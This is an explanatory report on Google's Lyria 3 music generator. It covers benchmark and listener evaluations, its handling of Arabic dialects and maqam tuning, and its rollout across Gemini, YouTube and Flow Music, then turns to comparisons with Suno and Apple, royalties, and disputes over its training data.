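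The reports also give a reason to be cautious about automatic scores such as those in TTM-Bench. YuE2's developers generated eight versions of each song and picked one, mainly by its score on SongBench, a program trained to predict human ratings. This selection raised YuE2's average SongBench score to 6.96, against 6.56 for Suno v6. But when experts compared the two without knowing which was which, 59.3% of their judgements favoured Suno v6 and 31.6% favoured YuE2.

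Automatic scoring programs can also give contradictory results. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, Mureka V9 came first of five systems on all seven SongBench measures, including melody, vocals and mixing. On AudioBox-Aesthetics, another program that predicts human ratings, the same model came last for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality. TTM-Bench uses different measures from both. Its comparison of Lyria 2 with Lyria 3 is more convincing because the votes on Lyria 3 Pro support it. There are no such votes to support its tie between Lyria 3 and Stable Audio, because neither version of Stable Audio appears in the Artificial Analysis rankings.

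### What reviewers heard

Reviews of the launch version cover the lyrics and singing, which TTM-Bench left out, but each is based on only a few songs. In Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini’s Lyria 3*, the technology writer Elton Jones first asked for "a grumbling hip-hop song bemoaning the snowstorm in New York City", with gritty beats and a distorted bassline. Jones thought the beat was decent but the song was bad, mostly because the rapper sounded like a Will Smith fan at an after-school talent show.

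The next request worked much better. Jones uploaded a photo taken with the wrestler Jake "The Snake" Roberts at New York Comic-Con and asked for a celebratory rock song about the meeting. The lyrics were a little corny, but Jones thought the song could pass for a wrestler's real entrance music and played it several times. The prompt also named Roberts and the event, so it isn't clear from the song how much Lyria 3 took from the picture.

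Jones's last prompt was for an energetic house track at 120 to 130 beats per minute that evoked a huge music festival. Lyria 3 produced a competent male-female duet that reminded Jones of many songs heard in clubs and commercials. Jones didn't report whether the tempo was right. Results also depend partly on chance, so another attempt at the hip-hop prompt might have produced a better rapper.

In *Gemini can now generate a 30-second approximation*, Engadget's reviewer also criticized the lyrics, calling them "alternately corny and strange", but found that the instrumental parts often sounded great. The reviewer reported that prompts could change details such as the tempo or the style of drumming.

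Amanda Caswell, who worked with well-known musicians before reviewing AI products, was more enthusiastic in Tom's Guide's *I tried Gemini’s new Lyria 3 in-app AI song generator*. Caswell asked for a comical punk song about a husband's to-do list, a pop song to encourage a son before a soccer match and an anthem about a day in a mother's life. Caswell wrote little about how any of them sounded, mainly praising how easy they were to make, and texted the punk song to the husband it was written for.

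## How well does it make songs in Arabic, compared with Suno?

Nobody appears to have published a blind listening test of Lyria 3 and Suno in Arabic, and Suno's lead in the vote rankings comes from songs in English. The evidence consists of an article that gives no details of any testing, a pitch analysis of a different Google model and a study of an older version of Suno. It suggests that both companies' models have trouble with traditional Arabic music, but it doesn't show which makes better Arabic songs.

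Google's main announcement didn't include Arabic among its eight launch languages. But the company's Middle East team announced an Arabic beta in *Ramadan greetings, now customized using Lyria 3 & Nano Banana* (2026), dated 19 February, and described it as available worldwide. Arab News' *Google launches AI music model in English, Arabic* (2026) had reported the launch in English and Arabic a day earlier, so Google offered Arabic from the start. Users can infer little about quality from the "beta" label, since the whole feature was in beta.

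The regional announcement adapted the English examples, replacing the childhood plantains with rice and beans, and Duncan the dog with a cat called Katkoot, which is Egyptian Arabic for "chick". Google also suggested asking for "an upbeat, modern Arabic fusion track for Ramadan". A fusion track can sound convincing with Western tuning and a drum machine, so it is easier to make than a traditional song. Google didn't specify which dialects Lyria 3 could sing.

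### Alanbatnews on Suno and Lyria

Alanbatnews' *Suno AI vs. Lyria 3*, an unsigned and undated article, compares the two for Arabic music. It favours Suno for popular songs because, it says, a large database of contemporary Arabic music helps Suno imitate their spirit and vocal expression. It prefers Lyria for instrumentals, especially those with the oud (a short-necked lute) or the qanun (a plucked zither), because it finds the resonance of the strings accurate. According to the article, both produce coherent melodies in Eastern scales but fall short at imitating improvisation.

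These judgements may be right, but readers can't check them because Alanbatnews doesn't give the prompts, dialects, number of songs, listeners or version of Suno. It also doesn't rate either tool's Arabic pronunciation or lyrics. It calls Suno's song length a key difference. Longer songs would have been an obvious advantage over a 30-second clip, but length has no bearing on how well either tool sings.

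Some of the article's technical claims are also doubtful. It says Lyria manipulates sound waves directly, but Google DeepMind says Lyria 3 works on compressed latents. It treats a 44.1 kHz sampling rate as a sign of studio quality, but ordinary CDs use the same rate. It also advises Lyria users to build songs with an "Add Section" feature, which Google had not announced for the Gemini app in February. The article is best treated as an opinion about the two products.

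A fair test would give both tools the same lyrics in several dialects and cut the songs to the same length. Native speakers of each dialect would then judge the songs without knowing which tool made them. They would need to score pronunciation separately from melody, because a catchy tune can make up for many mispronounced words.

### Why Arabic lyrics are hard to sing

Arabic speakers learn a formal written language at school and speak a regional dialect at home. The dialects differ from the formal language, and from each other, in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, and most popular songs are in dialect. The word for "heart", common in love songs, can be spelled the same way, with the consonants q-l-b, wherever the singer is from, but its pronunciation varies. It is *qalb* in formal Arabic, usually *'alb* in Cairo, where it begins with a catch in the throat, and *galb* in much of the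 Gulf.

A song generator has to infer the right pronunciation from the other words, the requested style or an explicit mention of the dialect. If it gets this wrong, or switches between dialects halfway through a verse, the song may sound absurd to an Arabic speaker even if it sounds fine to other listeners.

Short vowels cause a second problem, because everyday Arabic writing usually omits them. The letters k-t-b can stand for *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"). Readers work out the word from context. In a song, choosing the wrong word can change the rhythm as well as the meaning, because *kataba* has three syllables and *kutub* has two. A lyricist can add marks for the short vowels, but Google doesn't appear to have documented whether Lyria 3 follows them.

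Speech software already handles Arabic spelling fairly well. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a paper on a set of Arabic AI models, reports a test in which three systems read text aloud and Fanar's own speech recogniser transcribed the results. The share of wrong words was 1.42% for Fanar's system, 1.51% for ElevenLabs' and 1.55% for XTTS, a model fine-tuned on Arabic.

These results are encouraging for song generators, but they may not capture wrong short vowels, which are the mistakes that matter here. If the transcripts omit short vowels, as ordinary Arabic writing does, *kataba* and *kutiba* look identical, and choosing the wrong one doesn't count as an error. The developers had not yet finished collecting human ratings. Singing is also harder than reading aloud, since a singer stretches vowels over several notes and has to be understood over a band.

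### Maqam and the notes between the piano keys

Traditional Arabic melody is based on modes called maqamat (singular maqam). Each maqam has a scale, typical ornaments and notes on which phrases come to rest. Several maqamat use notes that a piano doesn't have.

Musicians measure such differences in cents. The distance between two frequencies, f₁ and f₂, is

cents = 1200 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

Neighbouring piano keys are 100 cents, or one semitone, apart. Maqam bayati starting on D has the notes D, E half-flat, F, G, A, B-flat and C. The E half-flat is roughly 150 cents above D, midway between E-flat and E. If D is 293.7 Hz, E-flat is 311.1 Hz, E half-flat is about 320.2 Hz and E is 329.6 Hz. The exact tuning varies between regions and performers. Writers often call notes like E half-flat quarter tones because they lie a quarter of a whole tone from the nearest piano key, although the step from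 D to E half-flat is three quarter tones.

A model that generates audio can produce any of these frequencies, but which ones it tends to produce depends on its training music. If nearly all of that music uses piano tuning, the most likely note above D is E-flat or E. Poor labelling can add to the problem. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025), a paper on fairness in music AI, criticises datasets that have labels as narrow as "melodic house" but group whole traditions under "world" or "ethnic". A model can't learn to associate the word "bayati" with its sound if the captions of bayati recordings just say "Arabic music". The paper also points out that MIDI, a common format for storing notes, favours Western tuning and rhythm, so converting music to MIDI may remove its quarter tones before training begins.

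#### Testing a Google model on bayati

Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) tested in *MazzikaAI* whether detailed prompts could overcome this in Lyria RealTime, Google's model for continuous music. Their system follows a person playing a keyboard and keeps rewriting the prompt so that the model accompanies the player. For bayati, the prompt includes the scale, a description of the half-flat E as the soul of the maqam, a request for slides and a "shimmer" on that note, and a warning against Western major and minor.

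The researchers replayed one recorded keyboard performance six times, three times with the maqam instructions and three times with a similarly long description of a generic Western scale. Each set of three runs produced about 18 minutes of melodic accompaniment, which software split into short frames and analysed for pitch.

| | With maqam instructions | With Western scale |
|---|---|---|
| Frames more than 35 cents from the nearest piano note | 22.4% | 14.9% |
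| Frames near the second note of the scale | 650 | 1,530 |
| Share of those frames close to E half-flat | 59.4% | 24.1% |

The large increase in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions hardly changed how often the model played the half-flat E. It spent about 386 frames close to that note with the instructions (59.4% of 650) and about 369 without them (24.1% of 1,530). The share rose because the model played far fewer ordinary E-flats and Es.

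The first row suggests more notes between the piano keys, although slides and vibrato would also count. But when Du and colleagues analyzed the sound as a whole, they found no peak at 150 cents. The energy around the second note was divided almost evenly between E-flat, E half-flat and E, with or without the instructions. One of the three runs with maqam instructions also did not settle on D as its home note. Du and colleagues conclude that prompts can push the model's output toward the quarter tone but can't make that tone a stable part of the scale. They leave open whether listeners trained in maqam would find the result expressive or out of tune.

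Prompts to leave something out didn't work well either. When the researchers listed instruments that must not play, an automatic detector found the excluded cello slightly more often than when they gave no list. The detector has no category for the oud, though, so it may have labelled the oud as a cello. Two expert musicians who tried the system complained mainly that the accompaniment kept to its own tempo instead of following theirs.

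This experiment is the closest available test of how a Google music model handles maqam, but its results don't transfer directly to Lyria 3. It used Lyria RealTime, which generates music from tokens in short chunks, and involved no singing. The keyboard performance came from a blues session, and a standard keyboard can't play a half-flat E, so the input may have biased the accompaniment toward Western notes. Lyria 3 could do better or worse with the same instructions.

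### How Suno handles music from different regions

Evidence on Suno comes from *Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla et al., 2025), which didn't test Lyria. The researchers collected information about some 9,300 artists in 79 countries, then had Google's Gemini turn each artist's profile into a short description of their style and a set of lyrics. One Turkish band's description, for example, included Turkish folk, Sufi music and Anatolian rock. From these descriptions and lyrics, the researchers generated 73,792 tracks in 147 languages with four commercial models: Suno v4, Udio v1.5, Mureka v6 and Riffusion FUZZ 0.8.

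The team used three audio models, including CLAP, which TTM-Bench also used, to measure how far the generated tracks were in sound from the artists' real recordings. The table gives the average distances in three regions according to one of these models. Lower numbers are better.

| | Northern America | Western Asia | Northern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v4 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| Udio v1.5 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
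| Mureka v6 | 8.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Riffusion FUZZ 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

All four models' output was further from real music for Northern Africa and Western Asia, the two regions that include most Arabic-speaking countries. Suno's distance for Northern Africa was 1.8 times its distance for Northern America, or 2.1 times (21.8 against 10.2) when measured with another of the audio models. These figures aren't specific to Arabic, because Western Asia also includes countries such as Turkey.

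The models also tended to drift toward mainstream pop. When Solak and colleagues asked Suno for ghazal, a form of sung poetry, the results were closer to real pop songs than to real ghazals. Mureka showed a similar drift in five of the six regional genres where the models had performed worst. An Arabic song could fail in the same way, with Arabic lyrics and a plausible oud over an ordinary pop tune. Casual users might not mind, particularly if they had asked for pop.

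The distances could exaggerate the problem. If real recordings from a region are older or rougher, a polished imitation will be far from them even when its melody and singing are good. The audio models that measure the distance may also represent some traditions poorly. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested five such models on six collections of music from around the world and found clear signs of Western bias. Results were weakest on non-Western music when the models had only a few examples to learn from. A review, *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026), also questions automatic scores but finds that music generators perform worse on under-represented traditions.

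Suno has since moved from v4 to v6, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, the pattern was consistent across four companies' models, so the cause is probably something they share, such as a shortage of suitable recordings. Lyria 3 could well have the same weakness, but Google hasn't published results by language or region.

Some researchers worry about the effect on Arabic music. In the University of Oslo's *How a researcher is working to preserve Arabic music*, Fadi Al-Ghawanmeh, who works on technology for maqam, argues that Western-centred tools have already biased how Arab musicians produce music, and in turn what Arab audiences like. The concern extends beyond maqam. Guedes (2026), in *AI is struggling to hear the Gulf’s music*, calls for technology with a deeper understanding of local traditions. The article gives the example of Al Ayyala, an Emirati performing art that AI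 has trouble recognising.

### Arabic in Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5

Google doesn't appear to have announced whether Arabic left beta with Lyria 3 Pro or Lyria 3.5, or whether either version improved the singing in Arabic. Since Lyria writes lyrics in the language of the prompt, an Arabic prompt should at least produce Arabic lyrics.

The difference in song length that Alanbatnews emphasised has narrowed since late March, when Google introduced Lyria 3 Pro and let paying Gemini app subscribers make tracks of up to three minutes. Longer songs are also a harder test of Arabic, because the model has to keep to one dialect and one maqam through several verses, while a 30-second clip may end before the model strays from either.

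## Where did Google put the model, and what did Apple do in the same month?

Between February and September 2026, Google put versions of Lyria into the Gemini app, YouTube, its video editor, its developer services and a music-making service it bought. Apple's February feature builds playlists of existing songs from a written description and doesn't create music.

### Dream Track changes its voices

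On the day Lyria 3 reached the Gemini app, Google also added it to Dream Track, which generates soundtracks for YouTube Shorts (short videos). Creators in the United States already had Dream Track, and Yawili and Hamed Torres announced that it was starting to expand to other countries.

The main attraction of YouTube's Dream Track, launched in 2023, was that creators could get a soundtrack in an AI clone of a famous artist's voice. Participating artists included Charlie Puth, T-Pain and Alec Benjamin. Lyria 3 generates original voices instead, according to Music Business Worldwide.

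Google's announcement gave no reason for the change, but invented voices make the tool easier to offer worldwide. To offer cloned voices, YouTube has to reach terms with each artist and can use only those who agree to take part. Invented voices need no such agreements and leave no named singer to credit or pay.

Google hasn't said how many people use Dream Track. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that more than 10 million channels published Shorts each day as of March. In December 2025, over a million channels a day used YouTube's new AI creation tools, according to Pichai's earlier *Q4 earnings call*. That figure covers all the new tools, so Dream Track's share could be small.

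### ProducerAI becomes Flow Music

ProducerAI and Flow Music are the same service under two names. The service began as Riffusion, an open-source hobby project by Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros that went viral in December 2022. The founders raised $4 million in October 2023 and launched ProducerAI in July 2025 with their own music model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*.

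On 24 February 2026, six days after launching Lyria 3 in Gemini, Google announced that ProducerAI was joining Google Labs, its division for experimental products. Roman (2026) avoided the word "acquisition" in the announcement, *ProducerAI*, but Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that represented Google in the deal, used it.

Under Google, ProducerAI switched to a preview version of Lyria 3. The app used Gemini for conversation, Nano Banana for cover art and Veo for music videos. Users could start with a request such as "make a lofi beat" and then keep adjusting the result, for example by adding reverb or a punchier bass. Elias Roman, who runs product management at Google Labs, contrasted this with tools where users enter a prompt and "roll the slot machine".

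The service took its new name on 17 April to match Flow, Google's video tool. In a post reproduced by the technology site KOCPC, the service described itself as "still the same team, with the same mission". Forsgren, by then a Google product manager, called it "formerly ProducerAI" in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (2026).

The renamed service could extend a track or replace part of it. 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’* lists suggestions from Google such as trying five versions of a guitar solo or replacing several choruses at once. In July, Google added song editing to Spaces, the part of Flow Music where users build their own instruments and effects by describing them. It also let Spaces split a recording into stems, separate tracks for parts such as the vocals and drums.

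These functions added much of what SiliconANGLE had said Google's tools lacked at launch, but competitors already had similar ones. Udio released an editor for moving, extending and replacing sections in June 2025, and Suno released a workstation with multi-track editing and stem separation that September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*.

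Flow Music has its own prices. rgb.ir's review *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion* lists a free plan with daily credits and paid plans at $6, $18 and $48. The $6 plan includes 3,000 credits a month, enough for roughly 600 songs at about a cent each.

In May, Believe, a company that distributes music to streaming services, agreed to offer Google's Flow Music to its artists and to users of TuneCore, its service for people who release their own songs. Believe was meanwhile blocking distribution of tracks made on what it called unlicensed "pirate studios". Whether distributors accept a generator's tracks can therefore matter as much to a musician as its editing tools.

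### Three-minute songs

On 25 March, Google released Lyria 3 Pro, which raised the maximum track length from 30 seconds to three minutes. Users could ask for an intro, verses, choruses and a bridge, according to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*.

At first, only paying subscribers could make the longer tracks in the Gemini app. The table combines the limits Android Authority reported with the limits for 30-second tracks on Google's help page. The minutes are calculated for tracks of maximum length.

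| Plan | 30-second tracks per day | Lyria 3 Pro tracks per day |
|---|---|---|
| No subscription | 10 (5 minutes) | None |
| AI Plus | 20 (10 minutes) | 10 (30 minutes) |
| AI Pro | 50 (25 minutes) | 20 (60 minutes) |
| AI Ultra | 100 (50 minutes) | 50 (150 minutes) |

AI Plus, the cheapest of these subscriptions, cost $7.99 a month at the time, according to Zenken's *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026). For work and school accounts, Google released Lyria 3 Pro to selected business, enterprise and education editions on 25 March (Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro*) and to more users on 9 April (Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app*, 2026).

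Google also began adding Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro to Google Vids, its video editor, where office customers and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use them to make background music. Businesses could try Lyria 3 Pro through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, to make things like game soundtracks or to build music generation into their own products.

Developers gained access to Lyria 3 through the Gemini API, which lets their software send requests to Google's models, and through AI Studio, a website for testing them. They could choose Lyria 3 Pro for full songs or Lyria 3 Clip for 30-second ones. *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* describes Google's sample applications, including an alarm clock that wakes its owner with a new song about the weather and the day's appointments. In another, Gemini analyses an uploaded video and writes a prompt that Lyria uses to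 compose matching background music.

According to rgb.ir, a full song from Lyria 3 Pro cost developers eight cents and a clip four cents, with no free tier. At that rate, a developer would pay $48 for 600 songs, while a Flow Music subscriber would pay $6. In return, the developer can build a separate product, such as the alarm clock.

On 17 May, Google replaced these daily limits with a general usage allowance that also covers music. According to Google, requests that need more computing use more of the allowance, which refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly maximum. Subscribers to the $100 version of Ultra get five times as much as those on AI Pro, and subscribers to the $200 version get 20 times as much. This system is more flexible, but it makes it harder to know how many songs a plan includes, and someone who makes a lot of videos may have less left for music.

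### Lyria 3.5

Google added Lyria 3.5 to Flow Music on 29 July. The company said the new version improved the music and made a track's tempo and length easier to control.

The Gemini app and the API followed on 4 September. App users could now pick a genre from a menu, choose vocals or an instrumental, choose a short or longer track, and start from templates for things like birthday songs. Google said Lyria 3.5 was available to all users and mentioned no subscription requirement for longer tracks, so non-subscribers seem to have gained the longer tracks that only subscribers had received in March.

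The developer API offered Lyria 3.5 for full songs but still used Lyria 3 Clip for 30-second ones (Constantin, 2026, *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*).

### Apple's Playlist Playground

On 18 February, Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026) described both companies' new features as music-focused generative AI, but the features differ in a basic way.

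Apple's Playlist Playground appeared on 16 February in a developer test version of iOS 26.4, the iPhone's operating system. An Apple Music user describes a mood, style or idea, and the feature returns a playlist of 25 songs. Apple's suggested prompts include "morning coffee music" and "disco songs that defined the 1970s", according to MacRumors' *Apple Music 'Playlist Playground' in iOS 26.4 Creates Playlists From Text Prompts* (2026). 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 beta adds new ‘Playlist Playground’ AI feature for Apple Music* describes it as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features.

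Apple's Playlist Playground was still a test for developers in the month when Google's feature reached the general public. Apple released iOS 26.4 to the public in late March, according to iDrop News' *Apple Music Just Got a Huge AI Upgrade in iOS 26.4*. Even then, the feature was only for Apple Music subscribers in the United States who had set their language to English, according to Engadget's *How to use Apple's Playlist Playground to make AI-generated mixes*.

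Both features interpret a written request, but Apple's Playlist Playground selects existing recordings from a catalogue, while Lyria generates a new one. Someone who asks Playlist Playground for 1970s disco can get songs from that decade. Lyria can instead create a disco song about a particular person's retirement party, which no catalogue is likely to contain.

Google's closest equivalent to Playlist Playground is YouTube's AI Playlist, which is a separate product from Lyria 3. RouteNote lists it alongside similar tools such as Spotify's Prompted Playlist and Amazon Music's Weekly Vibe.

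Pichai announced in the Q4 remarks that Google and Apple were using Gemini technology to develop the next generation of Apple's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features. He didn't mention Playlist Playground or Lyria, so the partnership isn't evidence that Apple's feature uses Gemini or Lyria.

### Who gets paid

When an Apple Music subscriber plays a song from an AI-made playlist, Apple owes royalties to the owners of the recording and the composition, just as it would if the subscriber had searched for the song by name. Playlist Playground can still change which musicians earn money by selecting some songs over others.

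No performer, label or songwriter receives a royalty when a track is played in the Gemini app. Google receives any subscription fee the user pays. Musicians whose work helped train Lyria could in principle be paid through the "partner agreements" Google mentions, but Google doesn't appear to have announced any payment for each song generated.

Generated songs can also reduce other musicians' income when users upload them to streaming services. Many services set aside a share of their revenue and divide it according to how often people play each song. Suppose a service has $1 million to divide and listeners play 100 million songs, so each play earns one cent. If AI songs add five million plays without bringing in new subscribers, each play earns about 0.95 cents. The other musicians together lose about $48,000, even though their songs are played as often as before.

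In February, a coalition of artist representatives accused Suno of causing this kind of dilution. The same argument would apply to Lyria songs on streaming services, but not to a birthday song sent to a friend. A private track could still cost musicians money if it replaced music the user would otherwise have paid for, such as a licensed track in an advertisement.

Little evidence so far suggests that people have stopped paying for recorded music. YouTube's Music and Premium subscriptions gained more paying users in the first quarter of 2026 than in any quarter since Premium launched in 2018, according to Pichai's Q1 remarks. This is weak evidence, because YouTube Premium also removes adverts from videos, and Lyria 3 was available for only about half of the quarter.

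### A billion users and 150 million songs

Google's main advantage was the size of its audience. The Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users shortly before Lyria 3 launched, according to Pichai's Q4 remarks. It reached 950 million in July (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 1 billion in October (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

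These figures count everyone who uses Gemini, including people who don't use it to make music. In the Q1 remarks in late April, Pichai said Lyria 3 had generated over 150 million songs since its launch in the app, or about two million a day over ten weeks.

150 million songs is an impressive total for a new feature, but small relative to the app's 750 million users. Even if each song had come from a different person, only about a fifth of users would have made one. The true share was probably much lower, because many people would have made more than one. The total also doesn't show how many people came back after the first week, or how many songs anyone played more than once.

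Suno's audience is harder to compare with Google's, because people go to Suno specifically to make music. The company evidently had paying customers before Google added a song generator to Gemini. In November 2025, it reported $200 million in annual revenue, and investors valued it at $2.45 billion.

Google doesn't need music to make a profit on its own, because a Gemini subscription also covers images, video and research tools. A song generator can be worthwhile if it makes the whole package more attractive. Pichai called the first quarter Google's strongest yet for consumer AI subscriptions and credited the Gemini app, but didn't say how much music contributed.

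### Suno after the launch

Bundling could hurt a specialist like Suno if people decide the generator in an app they already use is good enough. That risk grew in 2026 as Google extended its free offer from 30-second clips to longer songs and sold Flow Music to people who wanted to edit.

Suno nevertheless remained a strong competitor. In March, when Google released Lyria 3 Pro, The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* still described Suno as the only other high-quality generator. In September, Suno released its v6 models, which were ahead of Lyria 3.5 in blind votes on songs with vocals. Its clearest setback of the year came on 31 July, when a Munich court found it liable over memorised works and infringing output, according to Constantin.

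This evidence shows that Google did not quickly drive Suno out of the market, but it doesn't show that bundling had no effect. The $200 million in revenue dates from before Lyria 3, and Suno could have kept improving its models while losing customers or growing more slowly than it otherwise would have. Casual users seem the most likely to leave, because a free song in Gemini may be all they want. Musicians who need stems and multi-track editing have less reason to switch to the Gemini app, though Flow Music competes for them more directly.

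What happened to two smaller companies doesn't settle the matter either. Google announced its purchase of ProducerAI only six days after the Gemini launch, so the two sides had almost certainly started negotiating before it. Udio had apparently stopped improving its generator by the time Lyria 3 came out, so Google's new feature can't have been the cause.

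## What music was Lyria 3 trained on?

Google hasn't published a list of the recordings it used to train Lyria 3, or said how many there were or who supplied them. It says only that it had a right to use them. The detailed figures that often appear in coverage come from papers on two older Google models. Google hasn't said in its published statements that it used only licensed music, though some outlets report that it did.

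### Google's statements

In the launch post of 18 February, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" in training Lyria 3. That statement doesn't identify the music Google used. It also doesn't establish that Google had permission to use it, because a company can be mindful of copyright and still conclude that it doesn't need permission.

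The model card, published the same day, is no more specific. It says Google DeepMind trained Lyria 3 on "audio data" with text captions and filtered the data partly to improve "reliability and compliance", but it doesn't say what the data had to comply with. The same description applies to Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5, later versions that the card also covers.

When a Billboard journalist asked about the training data around the time of the launch, a Google representative first repeated the line about being mindful, according to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself*. When pressed, the representative said Google had trained the model on music that it and YouTube had a right to use, and based that right on the company's terms of service, its agreements with partners and "applicable law".

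Google used almost the same wording in its 25 March announcement of Lyria 3 Pro. Google Cloud repeats it to business customers under the heading "Commercial safety and responsible creation". The wording also helps sell the product, because a game studio that buys a soundtrack wants to know that nobody will sue over it.

Google has added little since. In March, The Decoder reported that the company wouldn't share more details about the training data, and Music Business Worldwide wrote in *Watch out Epidemic Sound* that Google was "carefully choosing the language". On its current product page, which features Lyria 3.5, Google describes filtering and labelling data to reduce harmful content but doesn't say where the music came from.

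### What a "right to use" could cover

Google's terms of service could cover music that people upload to YouTube. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* explains that uploaders grant YouTube and its affiliates a worldwide, royalty-free licence that YouTube can pass on to others. Every uploader accepts the same terms, so Google doesn't negotiate with individual musicians or pay them for this licence. An uploader may own only one of a song's two copyrights, as a band usually does with a cover version. In the musicians' lawsuit, the two sides dispute whether the terms permit Google to train a music generator.

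Partner agreements are contracts with companies such as record labels, music publishers and distributors. They come closest to what most people mean by licensing, but Google hasn't said which partners, if any, agreed to let it train Lyria 3 on their music. YouTube signed a new deal with Universal Music Group in October 2025. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said it included "really important guardrails and protection" for artists and writers around generative AI, according to Music Business Worldwide. His description could fit a contract that permits training or one that restricts it.

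"Applicable law" could cover music that Google used without anyone's permission. Anyone may use works whose copyright has expired. US law permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works as fair use, and EU law allows some automated analysis of works unless their owners have opted out. A company that considers AI training fair use could claim a right to use a very large share of all recorded music, though a court might disagree.

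Google also doesn't say how much of the music falls under each ground. Suppose it had trained a model on 100 recordings: 10 under contracts with labels, 60 that musicians had uploaded to YouTube, and 30 that it believed fair use covered. If Google were right about its terms and the law, its statement would be accurate, even though the owners of only 10 recordings had specifically agreed to AI training. The statement would also be accurate if Google had contracts for all 100.

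### The MuLan and MusicLM datasets

Google's researchers were more open about training data in 2022 and 2023. *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes the training data for the model that MusicLM later used to interpret prompts.

The team started with 50 million "internet music videos" and took a 30-second clip from each soundtrack, beginning 30 seconds in. Software then discarded any clip that was less than half music, leaving about 44 million. For the text, the researchers used the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, along with the titles of 171 million playlists that included the videos. Those features fit YouTube, but the researchers don't name the platform.

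Agostinelli and colleagues trained the music-generating parts of MusicLM on five million audio clips, totaling 280,000 hours, but don't identify the source of the clips. They trained two supporting components, which convert sound into tokens, on the Free Music Archive dataset, a public research collection.

The average length of a clip shows that these are separate datasets:

MuLan: 44,000,000 clips × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 367,000 hours

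MusicLM: 280,000 hours × 3,600 ÷ 5,000,000 clips ≈ 202 seconds per clip

The first result matches the "nearly 370K hours" that Huang and colleagues report. The second is about three minutes and 22 seconds, a typical length for a song, so many of MusicLM's "clips" may have been whole recordings. The same songs could still appear in both datasets.

News reports and court documents sometimes combine the two papers' figures. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*, the independent musicians accuse Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music" to train Lyria 3. The clip count comes from MuLan and the hours from MusicLM. If both described one dataset, the average clip would last only 23 seconds, which fits neither paper. The musicians describe the papers separately elsewhere in their complaint, so they may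 have meant to list two minimum amounts, but the phrase is misleading when quoted alone.

The combined figure of about 650,000 hours makes some sense for MusicLM, which included the finished MuLan model and therefore depended on both datasets. But the figure could count many songs twice.

Neither paper shows what Google used to train Lyria 3. Google's credits for Lyria 3 include five of MusicLM's 13 authors, among them Andrea Agostinelli. That makes it more likely that the team knew the older data well, but they may not have used it for Lyria 3.

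There are also technical reasons to doubt that Google simply reused MusicLM's data. Lyria 3 has a higher sampling rate and was trained on captioned material, so Google would probably have needed higher-quality copies of the same songs, as well as new captions. Google also had three years to find other music or sign new contracts.

### Billboard's report on the first Lyria

Agostinelli and colleagues warned in 2023 that music generators could misappropriate creative work and wrote that they had no plans to release their models. Google opened MusicLM to the public that May and announced the first Lyria model in November.

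Billboard reported in January 2024 that Google had trained its music AI on copyrighted recordings before approaching their owners. RightsTech's *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024) says these included major-label recordings. Google then showed the model to rights holders without having asked their permission.

According to Tubefilter's *YouTube trained its AI using pop songs* (2024), Billboard acknowledged that YouTube had secured "one-off licenses" before launching Dream Track, which cloned singers' voices. Some people in the music industry objected that YouTube had trained the model before obtaining these licences. A label that rejected the terms could presumably keep its singers out of Dream Track, but its recordings would already have helped train the model.

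Billboard's account, which it attributed to unnamed sources, is the most direct evidence about any Lyria model's training data, but it concerns the first version. Newton-Rex discussed the report the following month in *Google was once at the vanguard of ethical AI music development* and identified the model as Lyria. Newton-Rex, who had resigned from the AI company Stability AI over its view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, suggested that Google might no longer be among the more ethical developers.

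Google may have kept the same approach for Lyria 3, which came out two years after Billboard's report, or it may have changed it after the labels complained.

### Google's use of YouTube videos

Google has acknowledged training other AI models on YouTube videos. CNBC reported that these models include Gemini and Veo 3, Google's video generator, and that creators could not opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reports that Google told CNBC it used only a subset of videos and honoured specific agreements with creators and media companies.

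YouTube has more than 20 billion videos, so even a 1% subset would be 200 million, four times as many as MuLan started with. The use of YouTube to train Veo 3 is especially relevant to Lyria because Veo generates a soundtrack along with its video.

Google hasn't confirmed that it trained Lyria 3 on YouTube content. It declined to comment when asked, according to TechYes' *Google lyria music ai lawsuit youtube* (2026). TechYes still considers it safe to assume that Google did, citing earlier statements by YouTube. In a 2024 interview, for example, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that "some portion" of its videos might help train models like Gemini.

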